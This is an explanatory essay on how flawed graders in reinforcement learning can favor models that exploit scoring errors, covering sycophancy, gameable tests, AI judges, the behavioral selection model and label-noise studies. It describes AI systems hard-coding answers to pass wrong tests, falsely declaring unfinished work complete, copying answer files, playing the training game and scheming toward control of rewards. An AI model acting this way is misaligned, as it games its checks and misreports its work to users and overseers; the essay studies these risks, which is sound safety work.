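# Exploitable Graders: When Training Favors Tracking the Grader over Doing the Task

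## Graders, intended tasks and what training reinforces

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the system to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. AI companies use this method to make language models, which begin as predictors of text, better at mathematics, programming and conversation. The grader may be a person, a suite of automatic tests or another AI model, and every kind makes mistakes. If a mistake recurs in a recognizable way, an attempt can score well because of the mistake rather than the work. A grader with such mistakes is exploitable. The worry is that training with one will favor a system that pursues the score over a system that does what its developers wanted.

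The intended task is what the developers want the model to do, as opposed to what the grader scores highly. The policy is the trained model seen as a rule for choosing an output or action in each situation.

### The training loop

One attempt is an episode. In a coding episode, for instance, the model receives a bug report, reads files, edits the code and submits the result, and the grader returns a score. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the Chinese company DeepSeek sets out in detail what happens next. To train a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question and compared every attempt with its group. If r_i is the score of attempt i, the quantity that steers the update is the attempt's advantage:

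A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A further term limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy. Each step covered 32 questions, or 512 attempts, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million graded attempts. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

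The formula uses only the score, not the intended task, so an attempt that earns its 1 through a lucky guess or a fault in the answer checker has the same +1.73 as one that earns it by sound reasoning. The loop can strengthen only behavior that turns up in some attempt, a limit that works in the developers' favor. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, suggests that many current models finish training without certain high-scoring tricks simply because the tricks never appeared in their attempts.

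*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives an early and often repeated example of an agent scoring well without doing the intended task. The agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

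Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it a little more narrowly, as behavior that maximizes the score while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The term describes behavior, whatever its cause. The boat's agent could circle without representing a scorer at all. Large language models, as Wang and colleagues point out, can reason about how they are being evaluated, so the same behavior could have a quite different cause in them.

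### Four kinds of grader and their mistakes

Human raters mostly judge work that has no mechanical check, such as advice or prose. Their best-documented mistake is a preference for agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The resulting fault in models is called sycophancy. In April 2025, it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users so much that it was unreliable. Hiring more raters may not fix the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who rate under the same conditions may share a bias, and that a quality check based only on agreement among raters will not detect it.

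People are too slow to score millions of attempts, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards the model assigns. If raters choose the agreeable answer over the correct one 60 percent of the time, the best-fitting reward for the agreeable answer is about 0.41 higher in every such comparison. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that under light training pressure, agreement with users' false beliefs rises if, among the answers the model being trained already gives, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. Under heavier pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase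 agreement.

DeepSeek met a related problem with a reward model that it had trained on another AI model's preferences. To limit position and length bias, the company had randomized the order of the answers in each pair and kept preferred and rejected answers comparable in length. *DeepSeek-R1* nonetheless shows a run in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined. DeepSeek did not use such models to score reasoning problems, and it used them only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage.

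Test suites give a clear pass or fail, but they can still produce false positives, which are bad attempts that the grader accepts, because a test covers only the cases its writer thought of. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked an AI model to write code changes that would pass the tests of 49 real bug-fixing tasks without fixing the bug. For 11 of the 49, the model produced a passing change that behaved differently from the reference fix, and a stronger model did so for more than half. A change that behaves differently may still be correct, since many bugs have more than one good fix. But some of the passing changes that Rajan found in published training data are clearly wrong. One skips the exact item that the test checks, and another detects the test's random seeds and returns answers from a prepared table.

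A grader can also make the opposite mistake, a false negative, by rejecting a good attempt. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests that import a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it audited, though the figure is high partly because it had picked tasks that its own model often failed. A single benchmark can contain both kinds of error. OpenAI's later audit of a different benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that some test suites were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass.

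An AI judge is a language model that reads an attempt and decides how good it is. Judges can assess things that tests cannot, but confident wording easily misleads them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave five judge models records of customer-service agents, some of which had announced a refund or a booking change that never took place. Wording that asserted success raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task had been completed. On a measure of how well the judges told false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. Advani studied judges as monitors and trained nothing against them, so the result shows a weakness that training could reward models for exploiting, but not that training has done so. *Toward Robust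 LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve kinds of bias and found that even strong ones were highly susceptible to several.

### One task, three policies

A small example combines these mistakes. It adapts a case from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, in which a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, and some of the tests are wrong. Here an AI judge replaces the reward model.

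The agent has to write a function that counts the days between two dates. It can read and run ten tests, and it earns a point for each one the function passes. Nine of the tests are right. The tenth gives 365 as the number of days between 1 March 2023 and 1 March 2024, but the correct answer is 366 because 29 February 2024 falls in between. An AI judge then reads the agent's closing summary. It gives two points if the agent says the work is complete and one point if the agent admits a problem, without checking either claim against the code. An agent might approach this task with one of three policies.

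A task-tracking policy does the intended task even when the grader would reward something else more. It writes a function that returns 366 and fails the tenth test, then reports the failure and the reason for it.

Another policy also writes the correct function, but ends every job by emphatically stating that everything is complete and verified. Such statements happened to earn an extra point earlier in training, so the updates strengthened the habit. This is a local exploit, a learned habit that gains reward from one grader flaw without any model of the grader. As another example, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a coding model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about how it earns reward.

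A grader-tracking policy works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task. It sees that the tenth test requires 365, makes the function return 365 for that span, and writes a summary that the judge will score highly. Højmark and colleagues call this disposition reward-seeking, whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

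| Policy | Answer for the leap-year span | Closing summary | Tests | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-tracking | 366 | Reports the failed test | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Local exploit (summary habit) | 366 | Declares everything complete | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Grader-tracking | 365 | Declares everything complete | 10 | 2 | 12 |

If the tenth test is corrected to expect 366, all three policies write the same function, pass all ten tests and truthfully state that the work is complete, so all three score 12. The judge still leans toward confident summaries, but this does no harm when the work is finished. Wherever the grading is correct in this way, the policies produce the same output and get the same score, so training on such tasks cannot favor one policy over another. A developer who looked only at these episodes would conclude that all three policies are good programmers.

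These three are idealizations. A real network can combine them, behaving one way on coding tasks and another in conversation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states explicitly that it describes a model's motivations in order to predict its behavior, not to claim that they are distinct parts inside it.

The differences become visible when the grading changes. Suppose the developers replace the judge with one that compares every statement in the summary with the test results, and the agent then meets a hard task on which one test still fails when time runs out. The task-tracking policy still reports the failure. The summary habit persists but now lowers the score, so further training will tend to remove it. The grader-tracking policy, if it can detect that the judge is new, also reports the failure, because the judge now rewards accuracy. Its behavior has improved,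 but it is still following the same rule. Højmark and colleagues raise this as a reason the disposition may be hard to train away, since correction may change only what the model has learned about the grader.

When a customer uses the agent and nobody scores the result, the task-tracking policy still writes the correct function. So does the policy with the summary habit, though it will tell the customer that unfinished work is finished. The grader-tracking policy is harder to predict. It might act as if a grader were present, or it might aim at whatever most resembles a grader, such as the customer's first impression. An older experiment, which Højmark and colleagues recount, has the same structure without any grader in the agent's view. Its designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Only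 a level with the coin somewhere else could distinguish running to the right from the intended behavior of going to the coin.

The policies would behave differently again if a different set of coding tasks left the expected answers in a file that the agent could open. A habit of writing emphatic summaries wouldn't help the agent find that file, but a policy of looking for what will score would likely lead it to copy the answers. OpenAI's researchers and their collaborators saw a small example of this sensitivity to the grader in a partly trained model. The model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data nearby indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and it answered 4. One transcript can't establish how general this tendency is, and later experiments measure it by changing what models believe about their graders.

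The source of a model's reward hacking matters more than it may seem from the hack alone. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that a competent reward-seeker has an incentive to find new routes to its reward as its abilities grow, while a model with habits that training has fitted to particular situations is unlikely to produce unprecedented strategies.

The subject raises two questions, whether training favors exploiting behavior and, if it does, what the model has learned. In the date-counting task, exploitation scores 11 or 12 points, compared with 10 without it, although whether real training resembles that task is a matter for argument and measurement. The scores do not settle what the higher-scoring policy has learned. If the policy with the summary habit also has a habit of changing its code to return whatever a failing test expects, it too scores 12 and is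 indistinguishable in this task from the grader-tracking policy, even though it has no model of the grader.

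## The argument that flawed grading selects against the intended task

The date-counting example is easy to follow because its grader has two obvious faults. Several writers have argued that graders relying on human judgment will almost always have similar faults that are harder to see, and that training will therefore push capable models away from the intended task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a brief version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. *AGI Ruin* describes the mistakes of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." For example, raters might reward good answers except on certain subjects, where they reward whatever they already believe. A model that has to predict their scores would then do better by including this bias than by assuming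 that raters always reward good answers, so a model that learns accurately from the scores will learn the bias as well. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because a model could not predict them from the answers.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth about this passage, gives an everyday example. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95 percent of the day waiting in line, yet the lines make up only about 30 percent of what the visitor remembers. A system that plans theme park visits and is rewarded based on visitors' memories could raise its score by adding a memorable ride, even if that meant another hour in line.

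Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (July 2022) develops the idea through a story about training. An imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, from software to business advice, and much of the reward comes from people's judgments. Alex becomes a capable planner and gains situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and knows a lot about the people who score it. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the way essays are graded. She also assumes a "naive safety effort", in which Magma works hard to make Alex behave acceptably in everyday situations but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover by its own model.

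Under these conditions Cotra expects Alex to play the training game, which means making its behavior look as desirable as possible to the researchers while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever that earns more reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than by announcing it. Alex could also improve the daily efficiency of Magma's supply chain, which its evaluators notice, while letting the chain become more fragile in rare crises, which they don't notice. Cotra also argues that such a model would eventually try to seize control of its rewards. That claim needs further assumptions about what happens after deployment, and the argument about selection does not depend on it.

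### The premises

Without the story, the argument has five premises:

1. Graders make mistakes.
2. The mistakes are predictable, in that they recur for recognizable kinds of output.
3. The model can find these mistakes and act on them.
4. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores higher.
5. Nothing else in the making of the model offsets the difference in score.

The first conclusion is that training selects some policy that exploits the grader over the task-tracking policy. The second, stronger conclusion is that the selected policy is a general grader-tracking policy.

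There is good evidence that graders make predictable mistakes, since the biased raters, faulty tests and credulous judges already described all err in recognizable ways. The update rule strengthens higher-scoring behavior, at least when that behavior appears in the model's attempts. Whether a model can find and use the grader's mistakes depends on its abilities and on what it happens to try. Most of the dispute is about whether something else offsets the advantage of exploiting them.

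Cotra argues that better grading can at best let the task-tracking policy tie with the grader-tracking one. Let f be the share of episodes in which the grader-tracking policy exploits a grading error, and g the average number of points it gains in those episodes. In all other episodes it does what the task-tracking policy would do, so its average advantage per episode is f × g. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters, f and g should shrink. They could even reach zero, and then both policies would score the same.

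This reasoning assumes a policy that never misjudges its grader. Developers can plant false opportunities to cheat and penalize a model for taking them. If the policy takes one of these in a share h of episodes and loses c points each time, its average advantage over the task-tracking policy becomes f × g − h × c. With a 1-point gain in 2 percent of episodes and a 5-point loss in half a percent, this is 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005, so the task-tracking policy scores slightly higher.

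Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to Cotra's essay, accepts that traps will deter some cheating but predicts that a capable model will learn to tell many of them from real opportunities to cheat. If Alex finds a security hole by using knowledge of computer hardware that no engineer at Magma has, it can be fairly sure that no engineer planted the hole. The supplement also considers a series of graders in which sixth-graders judge how honestly the model talks to third-graders, ninth-graders judge how it talks to sixth-graders, and so on. The series ends with the best-informed people the company can employ, and the model can target their blind spots throughout.

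### What replaces the task-tracking policy

As in the date-counting task, a collection of local exploits can score as well as a grader-tracking policy. Both outscore the task-tracking policy, so the five premises don't establish which of the two training favors. Concluding that it favors grader-tracking requires a further premise, such as that training contains errors too numerous and varied for separate habits to cover, or that something else about training favors one general rule over many local exploits.

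People who agree that ratings are exploitable disagree about this step. Yudkowsky rejects it, arguing in another item of MIRI's list that training hard on an exact objective does not create an AI that pursues that objective in new surroundings. His example is evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness without making them pursue it. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth takes the opposite view and expects a model to end up aiming at its own concept of the rating process. He reasons that when the actions that get high ratings differ from those that make humans happy during training, a model gets more reward by aiming at the ratings. This is a reason to expect ratings rather than happiness to become the target, but it does not show that either is more likely than a patchwork.

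Wentworth also notes that Yudkowsky's claim about raters concerns what would happen if an AI optimized hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training produces such an AI. Tyre argues that early in training a model has no clear picture of the rating process, so it might first learn a simple lesson such as not hurting people, which is easier to learn. Tyre concedes that later training might reinforce a detailed understanding of the ratings and weaken such lessons.

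In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) thinks advanced models that learn from careless human feedback are likely to present themselves as better aligned than they are, because the feedback rewards it. If a rater asks a model whether it wants to help people, a warm assurance will probably be rated higher than a candid reply that its wants are hard to put into human words. Carlsmith considers it only plausible that such a model would also make reward its target. He treats this as a substantive hypothesis that the use of reinforcement learning does not settle.

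Carlsmith nonetheless initially favors the hypothesis, for a reason that supplies part of the missing premise. If a model has learned to follow its curiosity because doing so usually earns reward, developers can build a situation in which curiosity scores badly, and training will then penalize the motive. A model that aims at reward itself stops following curiosity as soon as doing so stops earning reward. A patchwork could also survive this training by adding a habit for each new situation, so the strength of the argument depends on how varied the situations are.

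*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports early experiments in which models trained in four games with built-in loopholes. The models' exploits were not always narrow tricks, but they transferred to other settings only to a limited extent.

### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a framework for comparing these possibilities. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that affects what the AI does in certain contexts. A robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for trash whenever trash appears near the center of its view.

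A pattern's influence is the extent to which the AI's behavior depends on it. One way to measure this is to disable the pattern and calculate how far the probabilities of the AI's actions shift. The essay suggests the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

influence = Σ q(a) ln(q(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the probability of action a with the pattern working, q(a) is its probability with the pattern disabled, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose a coding model would declare unfinished work complete 50 percent of the time without its summary habit and 90 percent of the time with it. The habit's influence is then 0.51. If training strengthens the habit until that 90 percent becomes 99, the influence rises to 1.61. In this framework, selection means such a gain in influence.

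Some patterns are motivations, which favor whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a particular result. To predict which motivations training will strengthen, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a coding agent, the arrows trace this sequence:

1. The pattern leads the agent to take certain actions.
2. Those actions affect how many tests the code passes, including any wrong tests, and what score the reward model gives.
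3. The tests and the score add up to the reward for the episode.
4. A higher reward makes the update strengthen the patterns behind the actions, so they have more influence when the company deploys the AI.
5. Influence in deployment has consequences of its own, such as more long-term power for the AI.

A pattern is fit to the extent that its actions increase its own influence in deployment, as traced along these arrows. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the file that records its rewards. It could edit the file, but this doesn't increase its fitness unless the edit also changes the reward that training uses. If the agent can't access the file, its best option may be to pass more tests, which raises both the recorded number and the reward. Training then strengthens the agent's interest in the file. The same motivation can therefore be fit or unfit, depending on what the agent can do.

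On this analysis, three families of motivation are maximally fit. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment or one of its close causes, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence would bring, such as long-term power, and pursue reward as a means to it. Kludges combine narrower aims, such as passing incorrect tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the highest-scoring behavior. Reward-seekers and schemers track the grader in training, whereas a kludge may consist entirely of local exploits.

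The motivation that developers intend does not earn the maximum score if the reward is flawed. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests gives up the points it could earn by passing incorrect tests and writing to please the reward model. The graph therefore supports the claim that exploitation outscores the intended task, but it also implies that grader-tracking and a good enough patchwork score equally.

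Training can also produce the exploiting behavior by changing a model's beliefs rather than its motives. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an aligned agent that loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer that an incorrect test expects. Training might make the agent want to take such shortcuts, or it might make the agent believe that the developers want them. The two resulting agents would behave alike until someone convinced them that the developers don't want these shortcuts.

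Since several motivations are equally fit, other properties must determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris call these properties implicit priors, by analogy with the starting probabilities in Bayesian inference. A single general aim may take fewer of the network's parameters to represent than a patchwork of ready-made responses, but the patchwork may run faster. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 follow-up from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, adds that a scheming model needs reasoning that connects reward to its long-term goal. If the model never uses that reasoning during training, it may lose it and become a plain reward-seeker.

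These considerations conflict, so the framework gives no firm reason to expect one general motivation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

### What could offset the advantage

In the Cold Takes supplement, Cotra expects an honest policy to earn "significantly less reward" than one that plays the training game. A reader questioned how large the difference had to be, and whether a better scoring rule could shrink it. Suppose evaluators assign a probability to each answer, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave the answer it chose. If they give a wrong answer 70 percent and the right one 30 percent, the model scores −0.36 for agreeing with them and −1.20 for telling the truth.

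The reader proposed judging many answers together instead. If the evaluators are well calibrated, they will be right on about 70 of 100 such questions. For independent questions, the chance that they are right on all 100 is less than one in a quadrillion, so a model that agrees with them every time is almost certainly telling them what they want to hear. They can penalize that pattern without penalizing an honest model, which agrees with them about 70 times.

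As the reader acknowledged, real evaluators are not so well calibrated, and their biases affect what they feel sure of. They could restrict training to questions whose answers they know beyond doubt, but the model would then get no practice on subjects where they are uncertain. Cotra replied that she had meant only that the gap is big in training under the "naive safety effort" assumption. She said more careful methods would narrow it, such as giving evaluators AI assistants and checking whether different versions of the model give the same answer to a question. She thought occasional dishonesty would probably keep some advantage, but a narrower gap combined with other advances, such as better tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, might lead training to favor honesty overall.

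This is a substantial concession, because a small gap leaves room for other influences to decide the outcome. For example, honesty might be simpler, because a model that says what it believes doesn't have to keep a separate story for its audience. Cold Takes grants that this could matter if honesty earned almost as much reward as dishonesty, but doubts it otherwise, since undercover agents manage to lie when their lives depend on it. The reader was skeptical that honesty is simpler at all. Questions in ordinary language are full of vague human concepts, so a model has to learn how people understand the world to answer them correctly, and it needs the same knowledge to exploit their mistakes.

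Training also stops well short of the highest-scoring policy. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat fitness as an important factor that other factors can outweigh. To illustrate their Bayesian analogy with invented numbers, suppose a model starts out 100 times as likely to develop the intended motivation as a reward-seeking one, and selection favors reward-seeking by a factor of 20. The intended motivation is still five times as likely. Developers can improve the starting odds by making the desired behavior very salient to the model, for instance in a written specification. They can also use inoculation prompting, which brings the instructions closer to what the grader rewards.

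The order of events may matter too. If a grader detects and penalizes a trick a few times early in training, the model may stop trying it and never discover a subtler version that would have scored well. The intended motivation may also survive alongside a few narrow exploits that the model uses where acting on that motivation scores badly. Such a model would cheat in some episodes without having a general motivation to satisfy its grader.

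Cotra considers it brittle to rely on any of this, because it means betting that deep learning is powerful enough to build a transformative model yet weak enough to keep favoring good behavior that predictably earns less reward. She also rejects the comparison with a child who learns early not to steal and still won't steal as an adult. The model has already been trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning starts, so it may adopt the aim of maximizing reward almost at once.

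The Cold Takes supplement describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would first show that a model can do something, such as recognize the color red, and then design training that rewards it for using that ability, such as by approaching red objects. They would then have to predict what particular thing the model will do instead, such as approach purple objects, and be right many times across different domains, which is a demanding standard. An intended policy can also persist because the model never tries the better-scoring trick, though this protection weakens as models become able to work out exploits by reasoning instead of stumbling on them.

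### Selection by developers

Testing, as well as reward, affects which policies survive. Companies test a model before releasing it, and they can change the training and try again if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that this works against misaligned motivations, provided that some of the tests use signals that played no part in training. A model that exploits its training grader risks failing the tests, and one that behaves well enough to pass them may give up reward in training. Under this kind of selection, a strict reward-seeker no longer has the best chance of surviving.

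Redwood Research describes one test designed to expose reward-seeking, called the honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated system, then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it realizes that the developers may then decline to release it, because it cares only about the current episode. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it might instead suspect that the developers will interrupt it and penalize the attempt.

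A schemer has a reason to refuse the offer, since it needs to be in use to get what it wants. So does an influence-seeker, a kind of fitness-seeker that wants to keep influencing the AI's behavior and will give up reward to do so. If developers discard every model that accepts the offer, they may therefore end up with one whose misalignment is harder to notice. Training against the test is similarly risky because a reward-seeker may learn to disbelieve the offer. Mallen and Shlegeris think that training that too closely resembles evaluations can make a model more aware of being tested, and that this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

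Redwood Research suggests that a company under no competitive pressure could avoid this trap without unusual difficulty by keeping some high-quality tests out of training. But if training consistently produced misaligned models, those tests would keep detecting misalignment. A company in a race would then have to release a model it knows is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or let its competitors get ahead.

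## Random noise, fixed mistakes and errors a policy can aim at

The argument depends on graders whose mistakes are predictable, but a well-known result about neural networks suggests that even very frequent mistakes may do little harm. Zack Davis discusses this result in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir claims that because human raters err, training pushes a model toward playing the training game. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible but can't reconcile it with experiments in which networks learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings should lead to disaster rather than a small loss of performance.

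Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, diluted each correctly labeled digit with 100 randomly labeled ones, and the network still classified more than 90 percent of test digits correctly. A network can learn the right label under these conditions because it is still the most common one. If pictures of a 7 have one correct label and 100 others spread evenly over the ten digits, about 11 of the labels are 7s, while each other digit has about 10. The network needs more data to detect such a small difference.

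The network also classified digits well when the wrong labels were skewed toward easily confused digits. But as Simplicia notes, the right label must remain more common than any single wrong one. If most sevens with a crossbar were labeled 1, the network would learn to classify a crossed seven as a 1.

### Noise redrawn at every grading

Similar reasoning applies to a grader that makes random mistakes. Let p be the probability that the policy's attempt is correct, t the probability that the grader accepts a correct attempt, and f the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the expected reward is

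p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + (t − f)p

As long as t and f are constants and t is larger, a policy can raise its expected reward only by being correct more often. If the grader flips 30 percent of its verdicts at random, then t = 0.7, f = 0.3 and the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4p. Improving accuracy from 25 to 75 percent then raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of from 0.25 to 0.75 with an error-free grader. The gain is 40 percent as large, but correct work still earns more reward on average.

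*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends this to training that compares each attempt with others in its group, as DeepSeek's does. On average, the advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of incorrect ones by (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a question that the model answers correctly a quarter of the time, this difference is 2.31 with perfect grading and about 0.82 when 30 percent of verdicts are flipped. Under the paper's idealized assumptions, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as t exceeds f. If f exceeds t, training drives the model toward incorrect answers.

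To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems. After training, it solved 20.8 percent with clean verdicts and 18.6 percent with t − f at 0.7. When t equaled f, it solved 13.4 percent, close to its score before training. When f exceeded t by 0.1, it solved 0.16 percent.

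Two graders with t − f at 0.3 gave different results. The model reached 16.0 percent with a grader that accepted 30 percent of correct programs and no incorrect ones, but only 14.6 percent with one that accepted all correct programs and 70 percent of incorrect ones. A weak model is seldom right, so a grader that accepts most failures will accept many more incorrect programs than correct ones.

The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and they might not have caught up with more training. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training that penalizes drift from a reference copy, as DeepSeek's does, settles where the penalty balances the reward. A weaker signal moves that point closer to the original model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe experiments by El Mansouri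 and colleagues that used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending heavily on the model.

How the flips are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short programming problems and tested it on 90 others. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to flip the verdicts on all attempts at it together. The average score was 0.890 without noise. It fell by less than one percentage point with flip rates up to 20 percent and by about two points at 30 percent, though given the uncertainty, the loss at 20 percent could be nearly three points.

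Flipping every verdict in a group reverses every advantage in it, so at a 30 percent flip rate the average update is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the clean one. Flipping the verdicts on individual attempts scrambles their ranking within the group. At a 10 percent flip rate, the final score was 0.863 with individual flips and 0.883 with whole-group flips.

Some apparent tolerance of noise may come from what a model already knew. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a benchmark with entirely random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. By the formula, random rewards should teach nothing about correctness, and Llama and OLMo2 models trained on them improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60 percent of their text.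 The Qwen result weakens the evidence for noise tolerance generally, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Mistakes that recur

Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots. A policy can learn from a recurring mistake, and what it learns depends on what the mistake is associated with.

| Mistake | Example | What training can learn from it |
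|---|---|---|
| Redrawn at each grading | A rater presses the wrong button | Nothing reusable; the signal is weaker |
| Fixed on one item | The answer key is wrong for one question | The wrong answer to that question |
| Attached to a kind of output | A judge credits any confident summary | A habit that earns reward on many tasks |

Training on wrong reference answers can lower a model's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang that replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers from the model itself. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct answers when a tenth of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The model can memorize a wrong answer if it is trained on the question often enough, but that answer won't earn reward on a different question.

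Weak tests can have a similar effect. In a study by Zhang, also in the review, incomplete tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model did not learn to exploit the natural gaps in the tests.

A policy can reuse an exploit only if it can recognize the grader's mistake and trigger it again. Whether it can do so depends partly on what it can see. Suppose a thousand tests each check for a different wrong value. A policy that can read the tests can exploit all of them by returning the value each one checks for, but a policy that never sees them has no common pattern to exploit.

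This is where the comparison with handwritten digits breaks down. Rolnick and colleagues' network could not affect which labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning the policy produces the outputs that the grader judges, so it can produce more of the kind that the grader gets wrong. In terms of the formula, f is no longer a constant. Suppose a share h of attempts are incorrect but contain a feature that makes the grader accept them with probability a. The expected reward becomes

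p × t + h × a + (1 − p − h) × f

If a is much larger than f, a policy can now raise its reward by adding the feature to its wrong answers, without getting any more answers right. It may even gain by giving up correct answers, if the feature is easier to produce reliably than correct answers are.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a grader judges every answer correctly, except that it accepts any answer that opens with a particular phrase. Before training, one attempt in a hundred combines that phrase with a wrong answer, so a developer who checks the grader on the model's outputs finds it 99 percent accurate. If training raises the share of such attempts to 80 percent, the same grader is wrong 80 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that strong optimization moves a policy toward outputs that were rare in a learned grader's training data, and that superficial signs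 of quality dominate the scores of those outputs.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this shift for a fixed grader that accepts all correct attempts and some incorrect ones. They track q, the share of accepted attempts that are incorrect. If the acceptance rate rises from 50 to 60 percent while q rises from 10 to 40 percent, the average reward goes up, but the share of all attempts that are correct falls from 45 to 36 percent.

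In a simplified model of training with very small, noise-free updates, they show that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here G stands for correct attempts, H for incorrect attempts that the grader accepts, and N for attempts it rejects. Each s is the direction in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of that group. The dot product is positive if changes that favor correct attempts over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct attempts. Learning to present answers neatly, for example, might do both. If the dot product is negative, learning the task works against the exploit.

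The remaining term is never negative, and it grows with q when the directions stay the same. Accepted errors then contribute more to the next update if the model already produces more of them. Exploitation can therefore reinforce itself, but the directions also change during training, so the growth may stop.

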